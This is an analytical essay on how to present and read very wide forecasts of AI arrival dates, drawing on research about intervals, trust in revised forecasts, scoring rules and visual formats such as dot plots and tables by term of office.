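In an often-repeated story, an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle and demands a number. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for researchers' reporting of exact predictions that their evidence cannot support. Economists often explain this practice as a response to incentives, since researchers may gain influence by giving audiences the certainty they want. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), Manski examines such arguments and concludes that the practice has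 some appeal in limited situations at most, and should not be general.

A "conventional certitude" is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws will cost. The office sends congressional leaders a single figure for each bill, with no measure of uncertainty, even when the bill makes complicated changes. Congress and the media followed these figures closely during the debate over the 2010 healthcare law.

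A single figure is convenient because legislators can compare it with a budget limit and opponents can argue from the same number. A government could adopt "AGI in 2030" as a planning assumption for similar reasons. Departments' plans would then be consistent, but they would all be wrong if AGI arrived in 2028 or 2045.

Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions, each stated as if it were certain. Officials face this when one adviser says 2027 and another says 2045, even if both privately give wide ranges.

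Official bodies can admit ignorance and still convey urgency. As Hurricane Harvey began to flood Texas in 2017, the US National Weather Service called the event "unprecedented" and warned that "all impacts are unknown", according to a summary by the National Academies. Few readers would have taken that as a reason to wait. But the rain was already falling, which gave the warning a credibility that a forecast of AI's arrival lacks.

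In 1996 the Bank of England began to show its inflation forecasts as fan charts, with coloured bands that spread out from the present and are paler for less likely outcomes. The whole fan covers 90% of the probability. In a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank drop the charts and explain risks through alternative scenarios instead. He concluded that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and received little public attention.

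The Bank agreed to act on the review and has since used scenarios more often. In May 2025, for example, it described one with weaker demand than expected and another with more persistent inflation. A scenario gives officials a possible cause of a different outcome, which a coloured band does not. It does not give the probability of that outcome, however, and readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast, as the reception of *AI 2027* shows.

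### Choosing a date or waiting for one

Writing for Forethought, Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to treat a wide range as permission to believe whichever date they prefer. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Ord expects many ministers to react this way when told how uncertain AI timelines are.

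The evidence is mixed for the prediction that policymakers will favour the convenient part of a wide range. Members of the public tend to favour the values they want to be true when a range is ambiguous. Policymakers at the Paris climate conference held on to their earlier views, but those views were not especially convenient, since most policymakers there thought the conference's goal unlikely to be met. Participants from emerging economies and countries vulnerable to climate change rated warming above 4°C as 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than other participants did. This could reflect their negotiating interests or a greater awareness of the danger.

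The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty resolves. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to resolve before transformative AI is almost here, and that officials who wait until then will have only hasty and blunt measures left.

Officials are sometimes right to wait for more evidence, but they can't tell when from the width of a range. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) separate three things that officials often combine under the word "confidence": how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much further study is likely to change the estimate. They argue that the third matters most in deciding whether to wait. In their experiment with 223 national security officials, each had a distinct influence on how the officials judged a proposed action.

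In 2010, intelligence officers told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama first asked them to find out more, but by the following spring they had run out of practical ways to do so, and the people in the compound might have left at any time. The official leading the search put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while the CIA's deputy director put it at 60%. Obama ordered a raid despite this disagreement, because waiting was unlikely to settle it.

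In 2007, George W. Bush decided not to attack a nuclear reactor in Syria, although analysts were almost certain that it was for military use. They believed it was years from producing material for a weapon, and they could keep gathering information in the meantime. Bush waited even though his intelligence was more certain than the intelligence Obama acted on.

By this reasoning, an official who finds "3 to 100 years" too vague to act on should ask how much the range is likely to narrow in the next two years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed several times in 2026, so useful evidence does arrive. But a forecast can shift earlier or later without narrowing.

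### The case for hedging

Ord recommends that governments hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake by betting on an early date.

Policymakers who hedge also have to plan for transformative AI arriving late. Ord uses the example of writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book's expected value is still 80% of what it would otherwise be. Officials can apply the same calculation to training specialists or founding a research institute. Ord adds that the leading AI companies, the government in power and public opinion may all be different by 2035,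 so policies designed around today's companies could be poorly suited to conditions then.

Hedging costs money, so policymakers have to decide how much to spend on each possibility. The interval alone doesn't help much, because it is consistent with almost any probability of an early arrival. Officials need the forecaster's estimate of that probability to judge whether a quick, expensive measure is worthwhile.

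### Evidence for and against

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presents timing mainly as a set of possible paths. It describes three paths to 2030 as plausible, in which AI progress slows down, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research. Governments can check whether a policy would still work under each path. But "plausible" can describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and stopping at 2030 leaves out most of a range like Ord's.

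*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives "plausible" a numerical meaning. Lohn argues that a single probability hides how little experts know about AI catastrophes. He recommends that officials keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

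Lohn measures the answers with two quantities from an established branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Since at least one of the six sides has a star, the Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, or 17%. Two sides are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

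Lohn applies the method to catastrophes, but it also works for the date of an event. Suppose an official is assessing the claim that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and knows only that a forecaster's 80% interval is 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that it arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later.

| Part of the forecast | Probability | Bearing on "within five years" |
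|---|---|---|
| Before 3 years | 10% | Supports it |
| Between 3 and 100 years | 80% | Could go either way |
| After 100 years, or never | 10% | Contradicts it |

The Belief is 10% and the Plausibility is 100% − 10% = 90%. The gap of 80 percentage points shows how much the interval alone leaves uncertain, and it gives an official good reason to ask the forecaster for more information.

The method becomes less reliable when an official turns these figures back into a probability. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it, ignoring the part that could go either way. Here that gives 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, but the forecaster behind the illustrative curve gives the event an 18% chance. A forecaster who has a full distribution should therefore report the 18% directly.

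Belief and Plausibility are more useful when experts give the same probability for different reasons. In Lohn's example, two experts could both give a 25% chance of catastrophe. One has strong evidence on both sides, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. The other knows almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. The second expert's estimate gives an official much more reason to pay for research.

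Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that such methods can produce strange results and that their inputs are still expert guesses.

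Lohn also expects that high Plausibility figures could prompt more aggressive policies. They might, but an official who wants to wait could quote the low Belief instead. Reporting "10% to 90%" could therefore recreate the problem of "3 to 100 years", letting both people who are alarmed and those who want reassurance pick the number that suits them. Lohn does not test how officials respond.

### Delay, hedging or neither

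Arithmetically, a wide range doesn't justify delay. Suppose a government programme takes five years to set up and is useful only if it is ready before transformative AI arrives. The table shows the chance that AI arrives first under the illustrative forecast and under a narrower one, also lognormal, with an 80% interval of 8 to 15 years.

| Work begins | 80% interval of 3–100 years | 80% interval of 8–15 years |
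|---|---|---|
| Now | 18% | Under 1% |
| In 2 years | 25% | 3% |
| In 5 years | 34% | 36% |

With the narrow forecast, an official can wait two years at little risk, but waiting five would be a serious mistake. With the wide forecast, the risk is substantial from the start, but each year of delay adds only three or four percentage points, so there's never an obvious deadline. An official who reconsiders the programme each year could keep postponing it for something more urgent without ever deciding that it was unnecessary.

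Another part of Vivalt and Coville's study provides the nearest experimental evidence on what officials do. They asked 308 participants to divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the evidence on cash transfers had wide confidence intervals, participants gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. So they responded to width when allocating money, though they may have neglected it when revising their beliefs.

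This looks partly like delay and partly like hedging, since participants moved some money to research but still funded the uncertain programme. The comparison with AI is loose, because more research can show how well cash transfers work, usually within a few years, but research on AI arrival dates may not narrow the range in time. An official who reacted the same way could spend money on forecasts when preparation would have been a better use of it.

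Officials may care more about the size of a proposal's effect, the political situation and whether existing resources can be used than about the proposal's uncertainty. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 US local government employees to choose between invented programmes. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. A favourable rather than unfavourable political situation added 8.9 points, and being able to use existing staff, budgets or programmes added 5.4. Statistically significant rather than insignificant results added only 4.2 points, and evaluating the programme with 5,000 people rather than 20 added 3.2.

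Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues contacted took part, few participants were elected officials, and none of the choices involved a forecast. But if national officials think similarly, whether they hedge against AI arriving early will depend less on how wide the forecast is than on whether someone offers them an affordable measure that their colleagues support.

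## What happens when the forecast changes or a date passes

Some years after officials put off a decision, they and everyone else who follows the subject will get a new forecast from the same forecaster, probably with different numbers. People will compare it with the old forecast and with what has happened since. When the event may be a century away, often nothing will have happened yet.

### How people read a revision

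People tend to assume that forecasters will narrow their ranges as they learn. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle told participants about a fictional climate scientist who published one range in 2001 and another in 2014. Participants trusted the scientist more if the range had narrowed than if it had widened. The same second range seemed better and more trustworthy to them when it followed a wider one than when it followed a narrower one.

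A second experiment moved only one end of the interval. Participants still saw narrowing as an improvement, but it no longer raised trust. Widening did less harm when the scientist raised the upper end than when they lowered the lower end, though for trust this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Løhre and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that a higher upper limit for sea-level rise can sound like a warning of greater danger instead of an admission of ignorance. With AI dates, the greater danger is at the early end. If their explanation is right, moving the early end from three years to one should reduce trust in a forecaster less than moving the late end from 100 years to 150, but they did not test forecasts of dates.

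Readers also take a single revision as the start of a trend. In one of five studies in *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015), 62 students in Oslo read that a scientist had changed her estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 to 40 cm, then guessed what her estimate would be in another ten years. Those told that her earlier estimate was 20 cm guessed 50 cm on average, and those told it was 60 cm guessed 37 cm. Across the studies, only 2–22% of participants expected a revised forecast to stay the same. Participants expected the trend to continue about as often when a computer had produced the forecasts, so they were not just assuming that people are reluctant to admit a large mistake.

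Hohle and Teigen consider it irrational to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who expected to raise the estimate next time should have raised it already. By the same reasoning, a reader who knows only that Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped from 2028 to 2030 has no good reason to expect 2032 next, and it then moved earlier. Showing more of the forecast history may correct this expectation. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that the trend effect disappeared when participants saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, such as 70% before a rise from 60% to 70%. They also found that people expected a trend to continue even when the two forecasts came from different experts. A news report that compares one person's old date with another person's new one can therefore suggest a trend that neither forecaster believes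 in.

Meteorologists sometimes hesitate to update a forecast because they fear losing trust. The evidence for this fear is mixed. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, gave 398 students pairs of snowfall forecasts, issued two days and one day ahead, and asked them whether to close schools. Earlier experiments from the same laboratory had found that inconsistent forecasts lowered trust, though less than inaccurate ones did. In the 2023 study, which used real forecasts from a 2017 storm, trust was slightly higher when revisions were larger. Errors lowered trust, with each extra inch between the last forecast and the actual snowfall raising the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Adding the probability of six inches or more slightly reduced this loss of trust.

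Those students saw 130 forecasts and learned each outcome immediately, so they could see that later forecasts were better. A reader of AI forecasts sees a few revisions and no outcome, and so has little to go on when deciding whether a forecaster who revises has learned something or is confused.

### How waiting moves the median

A forecaster can have to revise a date without learning anything except that the event hasn't happened. Suppose that the illustrative forecast, with its 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and its median of 17, was correct when the forecaster made it. Five years pass without the event. If F(t) is the original chance of arrival by year t, the new chance is

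P(arrival by t, given none by year 5) = [F(t) − F(5)] / [1 − F(5)]

F(5) is 18%, so 82% of the original probability remains. The new median splits this remainder in half, so it falls where F(t) = 18% + 41% = 59%. The original curve reaches that level at about 24 years. The table repeats the calculation for longer waits.

| Years passed without the event | Median, counted from the original forecast | Median wait from then on | 80% interval from then on | Chance in the next 5 years |
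|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 years | 17 years | 3–100 years | 18% |
| 5 | 24 years | 19 years | 2–112 years | 20% |
| 10 | 32 years | 22 years | 3–127 years | 17% |
| 20 | 48 years | 28 years | 3–154 years | 14% |

After five years, then, the event seems further away than it did at the start. Each uneventful year rules out some of the early dates and makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one. This doesn't happen with a narrow forecast. If the 80% interval is 8 to 15 years, the median remaining wait falls from 11 years at the start to 6 after five years and about 2 after ten.

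In 2031, a forecaster using the same curve as in 2026 would move the forecast date for AI from 2043 to 2050, even though the chance of arrival in the next five years would have risen slightly, from 18% to 20%. A newspaper could truthfully report the later date, and readers would probably assume that the forecaster had changed their mind and that the danger had receded. The 80% interval would also have widened, from a ratio of 33 to nearly 50, which participants in the climate experiments might have taken as a sign of declining skill.

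This complicates the case against the trend effect. At the start of the five years, the forecaster gives the event a 34% chance of happening within ten years. There is an 18% chance that it will happen in the first five, which would raise that figure to 100%, and an 82% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 20%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 34%, so the forecaster expects no change on average. But as long as the event doesn't happen and no other evidence comes in, the median will keep moving later, and readers who expect another delay will be right.

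Other evidence can outweigh the effect of time passing without the event. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier several times in 2026. A forecaster can help readers separate the two effects by stating in advance how the passage of time alone would change the forecast: "If nothing has happened by 2031, my median will move to about 2050, even if I learn nothing else."

### What counts as a miss

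With the illustrative forecast, there is a 90% chance that nothing will have happened after three years and a 75% chance after seven. A reader who remembers only "three years" will call the forecast a failure in the fourth year, although the forecaster thought this outcome very likely. Ord writes in Forethought that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they take it as a median. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027* and worries that people will dismiss the wider community warning about AI as well as its authors.

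Critics can use one forecaster's missed date to argue against other people's warnings. In a September commentary, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) used the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists to argue against "AI doomerism". The prediction was about one profession, so its failure is little evidence about when AI might become able to take over the world. A single memorable date makes this kind of reasoning easy, though one partisan article doesn't show how many readers reason this way.

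Readers who remember the whole interval will probably judge the forecast more kindly. In experiments by Teigen and colleagues, people treated the ends of a range as the line between right and wrong, a pattern the researchers call the boundary effect. People rated a geologist who had predicted that lava would flow 5 to 55 km about as correct when it reached 55 km as when it reached 45 km, but much less correct when it reached 65 km. The effect persisted even when people were told that the range had only a 50% or 70% chance of being right, although forecasters choose where such a range ends.

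The best estimate inside the range had surprisingly little effect on how correct people thought a forecast was. In a study of 170 Norwegian students, some read a forecast that a flood would reach 2 to 8 km, with 5 km most likely, and others read a forecast of 5 to 7 km, with 6 km most likely. The flood reached 8 km. The students rated the wide forecast as more correct, even though its best estimate was further from the actual distance. The difference in ratings was even larger among students who were good with numbers.

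If the boundary effect applies to dates, readers would judge a forecast of "3 to 100 years" wrong if the event happened at 35 months and right if it happened at 37 months, even though the forecaster considers the two about equally likely. An event in year 90 would also seem as well predicted as one in year 17, so readers would have no reason to check whether the median was accurate.

A forecast that says something "can" happen may still seem accurate when the outcome falls outside the predicted range. In the last experiment, 195 students completed two hydrologists' statements about a lake that was expected to rise by 20 to 60 cm. Most wrote that it would "most likely" rise by 40 cm and that it "can" rise by 60 cm. When the water rose by 70 cm, they still considered the second statement fairly accurate. People may be similarly lenient about "AI can arrive within three years" if it takes seven,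 partly because the statement commits the forecaster to so little.

When an event that was forecast as improbable happens, forecasters lose less credibility if they stated the probability as a number rather than in words. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, reports three experiments in which a geological expert gave a low probability that lava, floodwater or a forest fire would reach a certain distance, and it did. Participants rated the expert's trustworthiness and knowledge before and after the event. In the first experiment, with 291 people, the expert who had said "20% likelihood" lost the least credibility and the one who had said "unlikely" lost the most. The expert who had said "unlikely (20% likelihood)" also did significantly worse than the one who had given only the number. The researchers suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening,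 so its occurrence seems to contradict the forecast.

In the other two experiments, probability ranges of 10–30% and 15–25% did about as well as a plain 20%. Format had no clear effect on decisions such as whether to evacuate a city. These results don't apply to ranges of dates, because the experiments tested ranges of probability, but they are relevant to the early end of an AI forecast. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI arriving within three years should say "10%" rather than "unlikely", because "unlikely" would look much worse if AI arrived in two years.

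Jenkins and colleagues note, however, that in their earlier work format made no difference when a "likely" event failed to occur. So a forecaster who says "78% within 50 years" may lose as much credibility as one who says "likely within 50 years" if the event has not happened after 50 years.

Admitting uncertainty at the start seems to help when a claim turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. New evidence then contradicted the statement. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), trust fell less if the authority had admitted uncertainty in its first statement, and explaining the reason for the uncertainty did no apparent harm. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*,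 a review, describes a similar finding by Batteux and colleagues for a claim about how well a vaccine worked. In the trust experiments, vague admissions of doubt often reduced trust slightly at first. These results suggest that such admissions can make up for some of that loss later if the forecast goes wrong.

### Whether a wide range can be wrong

A sceptic may object that this protection is undeserved. If AI still hasn't arrived after a century, nobody will be left to hold the forecaster to account. Someone who knew nothing about AI could give the same range and be right just as often.

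The objection is sound against the bare interval, which is a good reason to ask for more than the interval. The same forecaster can state an 18% chance within five years and a 34% chance within ten, and anyone can score those figures when the dates arrive. One common method is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table compares three forecasters on whether AI will arrive within five years, assuming the true chance is 18%.

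| Stated chance | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Forecasting 50% to avoid committing doesn't protect them either, because it scores 0.25 on average.

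A different rule scores the interval itself. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses the nearer end. The multiplier of ten makes it best for forecasters to report their true 10th and 90th percentiles. Measured in natural logarithms of the years, "3 to 100" always has a width penalty of ln(100/3), or 3.5, while "8 to 15" has a width penalty of only 0.6 but risks a large penalty for missing. The narrow range scores better if the event arrives between about 6 and 20 years from now, which has a 32% chance under the illustrative curve. Over all possible dates, the narrow range has an average penalty of 9.3, compared with 4.8 for the wide range.

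That reverses the result for the readers modelled on Yaniv and Foster's participants, who would prefer the narrow range more often than not. The main difference is that those readers forgive a near miss, whereas this rule holds forecasters to the 80% they claimed. It also penalises needless width. A forecaster with the same beliefs who said "1 to 1,000 years" would incur a penalty of 6.9 for the width alone.

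A score from a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, however. In the table of Brier scores, even if 18% is the correct probability, the forecaster who said 2% will beat the one who said 18% in 82% of cases, because the event will probably not happen in five years. Distinguishing good judgement from luck requires scores on many questions, and the arrival of AI provides only one.

### Scoring nearer predictions

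Forecasters can get around this by also predicting things that will be known sooner, such as benchmark scores or company revenue. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He later checked 18 months of his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that most had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

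In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

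The largest error was in mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. If so, his Brier score on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

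Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated intervals, and the other two were much too slow. This is weak evidence about whether the intervals were wide enough. If they were 80% intervals, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Some of the three successes were also provisional, because Todd was writing in October about end-of-year values. The direction of the errors is more informative, but the misses are not independent. Todd traces many of them to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and says his forecasts improved once he had corrected for it.

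Other scorekeepers have reached nearly the opposite verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI, and by August it counted one hit and four misses. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Loud predictions tend to give early dates, and "missed" covers both those that come true a year late and those that never do. Todd allowed for lateness and found that when company leaders promised something in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate.

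*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for other changes in the rate of progress. The estimate depends on the averaging method, and giving equal weight to each prediction, instead of each category, would have raised the February figure to 75%. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo were also marking their own work, although their predictions are public and anyone can repeat the exercise.

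Readers can use such scores to decide whom to trust about the next few years, but the scores only partly test a century-wide forecast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though they underestimated what AI could do. Ord's forecast is about AI that transforms the world, so fast progress on benchmarks is a reason to take its early dates more seriously, while the lack of visible economic change is a reason to keep some of the late ones. Today's readers will not see a score for the latest dates in the range.

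## Ways of presenting a very wide forecast

If a forecaster publishes only "3 to 100 years", readers have to guess how likely the event is to happen early, and critics have almost no way to score the forecast. The forecaster could instead present the same forecast as a pair of intervals, a table, a graph, a few words or a set of stories. These can all be accurate and still give readers quite different ideas of when the event will happen.

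### From one number to two intervals

The shortest honest way to present a very wide forecast is to give the median and say what it means, as in "There is a 50% chance that it will happen within 17 years." Readers learn the midpoint of the forecast but not how wide it is. If an editor shortens the sentence to "2043", readers no longer see the 50% chance and may treat the year as a deadline.

A single interval needs a longer sentence: "There is an 80% chance that it will happen between 3 and 100 years from now, a 10% chance that it will happen sooner, and a 10% chance that it will happen later or never." This covers both tails but does not show the early peak. Readers could also mistake "3 to 100 years" for a gradual change that begins in 3 years and finishes in 100. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018)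 describes a similar mistake in weather forecasting, where people take the lower end of a range for the day's high temperature to be the day's low.

Giving a range and the probability that the outcome will fall within it can slightly increase trust in a forecast. Joslyn and LeClerc (2016), in *Climate Projections and Uncertainty Communication*, found this in two experiments, which LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), appears to describe in more detail. The first experiment analysed answers from 784 readers of a weather blog and the second from 806 online workers. Everyone read projections of a 3°F rise in temperature and a 6-inch rise in sea level. Some also read that there was a 90% chance of a rise between 2 and 4°F, and between 3 and 9 inches. In both experiments, the ranges raised trust by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale.

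The gain was small, and barely statistically significant among the online workers. Still, it contrasts with the unemployment and COVID-19 experiments, where adding a range slightly lowered trust in the number. LeClerc's participants read about the distant future, where they may have expected a range, and they also saw the range's coverage. Either difference could explain the result. The ranges had width ratios of only 2 and 3, so the finding is weak evidence about a ratio of 33.

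LeClerc also asked participants for the lowest and highest rises that would not surprise them. Among online workers, the two figures were 3.6°F apart on average for those who had seen only "3°F" and 3.2°F apart for those who had seen the range. So people who see a single number do not necessarily take it as exact. A reader who sees only "2043" may also add a margin, but probably not one that stretches from 2029 to 2126.

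A forecaster can show more of the distribution by also giving a narrower interval inside the wide one. In the illustrative forecast, there is a 50% chance of arrival between 7 and 44 years from now, and an 80% chance between 3 and 100. The table shows how much this helps a reader who spreads each block of probability evenly over the years it covers.

| What the reader sees | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
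|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 12% | 16% | 28% | 49% |
| 50% and 80% intervals | 18% | 29% | 49% | 77% |
| Both intervals and the median | 18% | 33% | 57% | 77% |
| Forecaster's own figures | 18% | 34% | 61% | 78% |

Two intervals and a median contain almost as much information as the whole curve, but few people will do the arithmetic needed to extract it. Nested intervals did poorly when Fernandes and colleagues tested them. They asked 408 online workers to decide when to leave for a simulated bus, and paid them more for better decisions. Each person made up to 40 decisions with one of ten displays and found out after each one when the bus had come. One display drew a 50% interval inside a 95% interval. Even by the end, some decisions made with it were likely to earn less than 70% of the best possible expected payoff, as were some decisions by people who had been shown no uncertainty.

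Marking the median on a graph has a small drawback. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) compared four kinds of uncertainty display with and without the mean marked, and found that marking it slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, as if they were paying less attention to the uncertainty. In the trust experiments, however, a range seemed to do more harm without a central estimate than with one, though that evidence was weak. The median is probably worth including for most readers of an AI forecast, because without it they are likely to assume the midpoint of the range, 51.5 years.

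The placement of the median may matter too. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues first considered printing each bus's predicted time at the edge of the screen, as the existing app did. They concluded that this let users ignore the uncertainty, so they moved the time onto the graph. A web page about AI could similarly print "17 years: even chance" on the graph instead of in large type above it.

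### Probabilities by date and by term of office

The bottom row of the table above is also a way to present the forecast. It shows how likely an early arrival is, which is what an interval leaves least clear.

Several probabilities are safer than one because readers face different decisions. Three of the bus displays were sentences giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a stated time or later. People did nearly as well with the 60% and 99% versions as with some of the best graphs, but with the 85% version they did little better than people who were shown no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues think a single probability suits only some situations, so there is no reason to expect 60% or 99% to work best everywhere. A student choosing a four-year degree can't use the 80% interval to find the chance of arrival within four years, which is 14% in the illustrative forecast.

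The closest test of a table by date comes from the same experiment, which included a graph of how the chance of catching the bus fell as people waited longer. This graph is a cumulative curve turned upside down, and a table by date lists a few points on such a curve. People made better decisions with it than with ordinary probability curves or nested intervals, although designers have worried that the public would find cumulative curves confusing. Forethought reproduces a 2023 summary by the research group Epoch AI that draws leading AI forecasts as cumulative curves. Readers can see where each curve crosses 10% and 90%, and those points are always at least 50 years apart.

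Readers can misunderstand the table by treating "34% within 10 years" as the chance for years 5 to 10 alone. Separate periods avoid this but cause a different problem:

| Period | Chance | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 18% | 3.6% |
| Next 5 years | 16% | 3.2% |
| Next 40 years | 44% | 1.1% |
| Later or never | 22% | |

The third row has the largest percentage only because it covers the most years. The danger per year is lower after the first decade than during it.

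People often misunderstand a probability given for a period of time. *Uncertainty and decision making*, a study of decisions to evacuate a hypothetical town near a volcano, found that many participants had a poor grasp of how the probability and the period are related. They misjudged the overall likelihood of an eruption, and more of them chose to evacuate in the version where an eruption was less likely. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 earlier reviews of risk communication, also reports that people often misunderstand forecast periods, although the public can understand forecast probabilities if they are explained carefully. Short periods limit the error that Doyle and colleagues found. People tend to expect an event near the end of its window, but this can mislead them by only a few years if the window is five years long.

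A very wide forecast is best divided into periods that match a decision. For example, Ord divided Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for expert-level AI into US presidential terms.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, until January 2029 | 28% | About 10% |
| Next term | 35% | About 9% |
| The term after that | 13% | About 3% |
| Later | 24% | |

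An official who will leave office in January 2029 can see at once that they have more than a one in four chance of having to deal with expert-level AI themselves. Ord warns against planning only for the next term just because it has the highest figure. Such a plan would be wrong 65% of the time, including the 28% of cases in which AI would arrive before the plan started. The last column shows that the next term has the highest figure only because the current one had less than three years left.

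This format doesn't show how long the tail is, since 24% could cover two more terms or twenty. The difference hardly matters for planning the next election, but it matters a great deal for designing a pension system. The split also goes out of date quickly, as the changes to Kokotajlo's forecast during 2026 showed, so the table should include the date of the forecast. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials understand a forecast better when it follows their own calendar.

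### Twenty dots

Many people find it easier to count cases than to judge areas under a curve. Kay and colleagues therefore developed the quantile dot plot, which replaces a probability curve with a fixed number of dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. Random draws from the distribution would produce a different picture each time, so the designer places the dots at evenly spaced percentiles, in this case the 2.5th, 7.5th, 12.5th and so on to the 97.5th.

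In the illustrative forecast, the first dot falls at 1.2 years, the tenth at 16 and the last at about 253. On a linear axis that fits all the dots, the first ten would crowd into about 6% of the width. A log axis would spread them out but cause other misreadings, so stacking the dots in labelled groups is simpler for most readers.

| Under 5 years | 5–10 years | 10–25 years | 25–50 years | 50–100 years | Over 100 years or never |
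|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ●●●● | ●●● | ●●●●● | ●●●● | ●● | ●● |

Four of the 20 dots fall within five years, so a reader who counts them gets 20%, close to the forecaster's 18%. Seven fall within ten years, which gives 35%, compared with the forecaster's 34%. Each dot represents 5%, so the plot can't show much smaller chances, such as the 2% chance of arrival within a year. The groups also cover different lengths of time, which makes 10–25 years look like the peak. Some readers may mistake each dot for an expert's prediction, especially if they know that forecasters disagree. A caption such as "Imagine 20 equally likely futures" might prevent that, but it would need testing.

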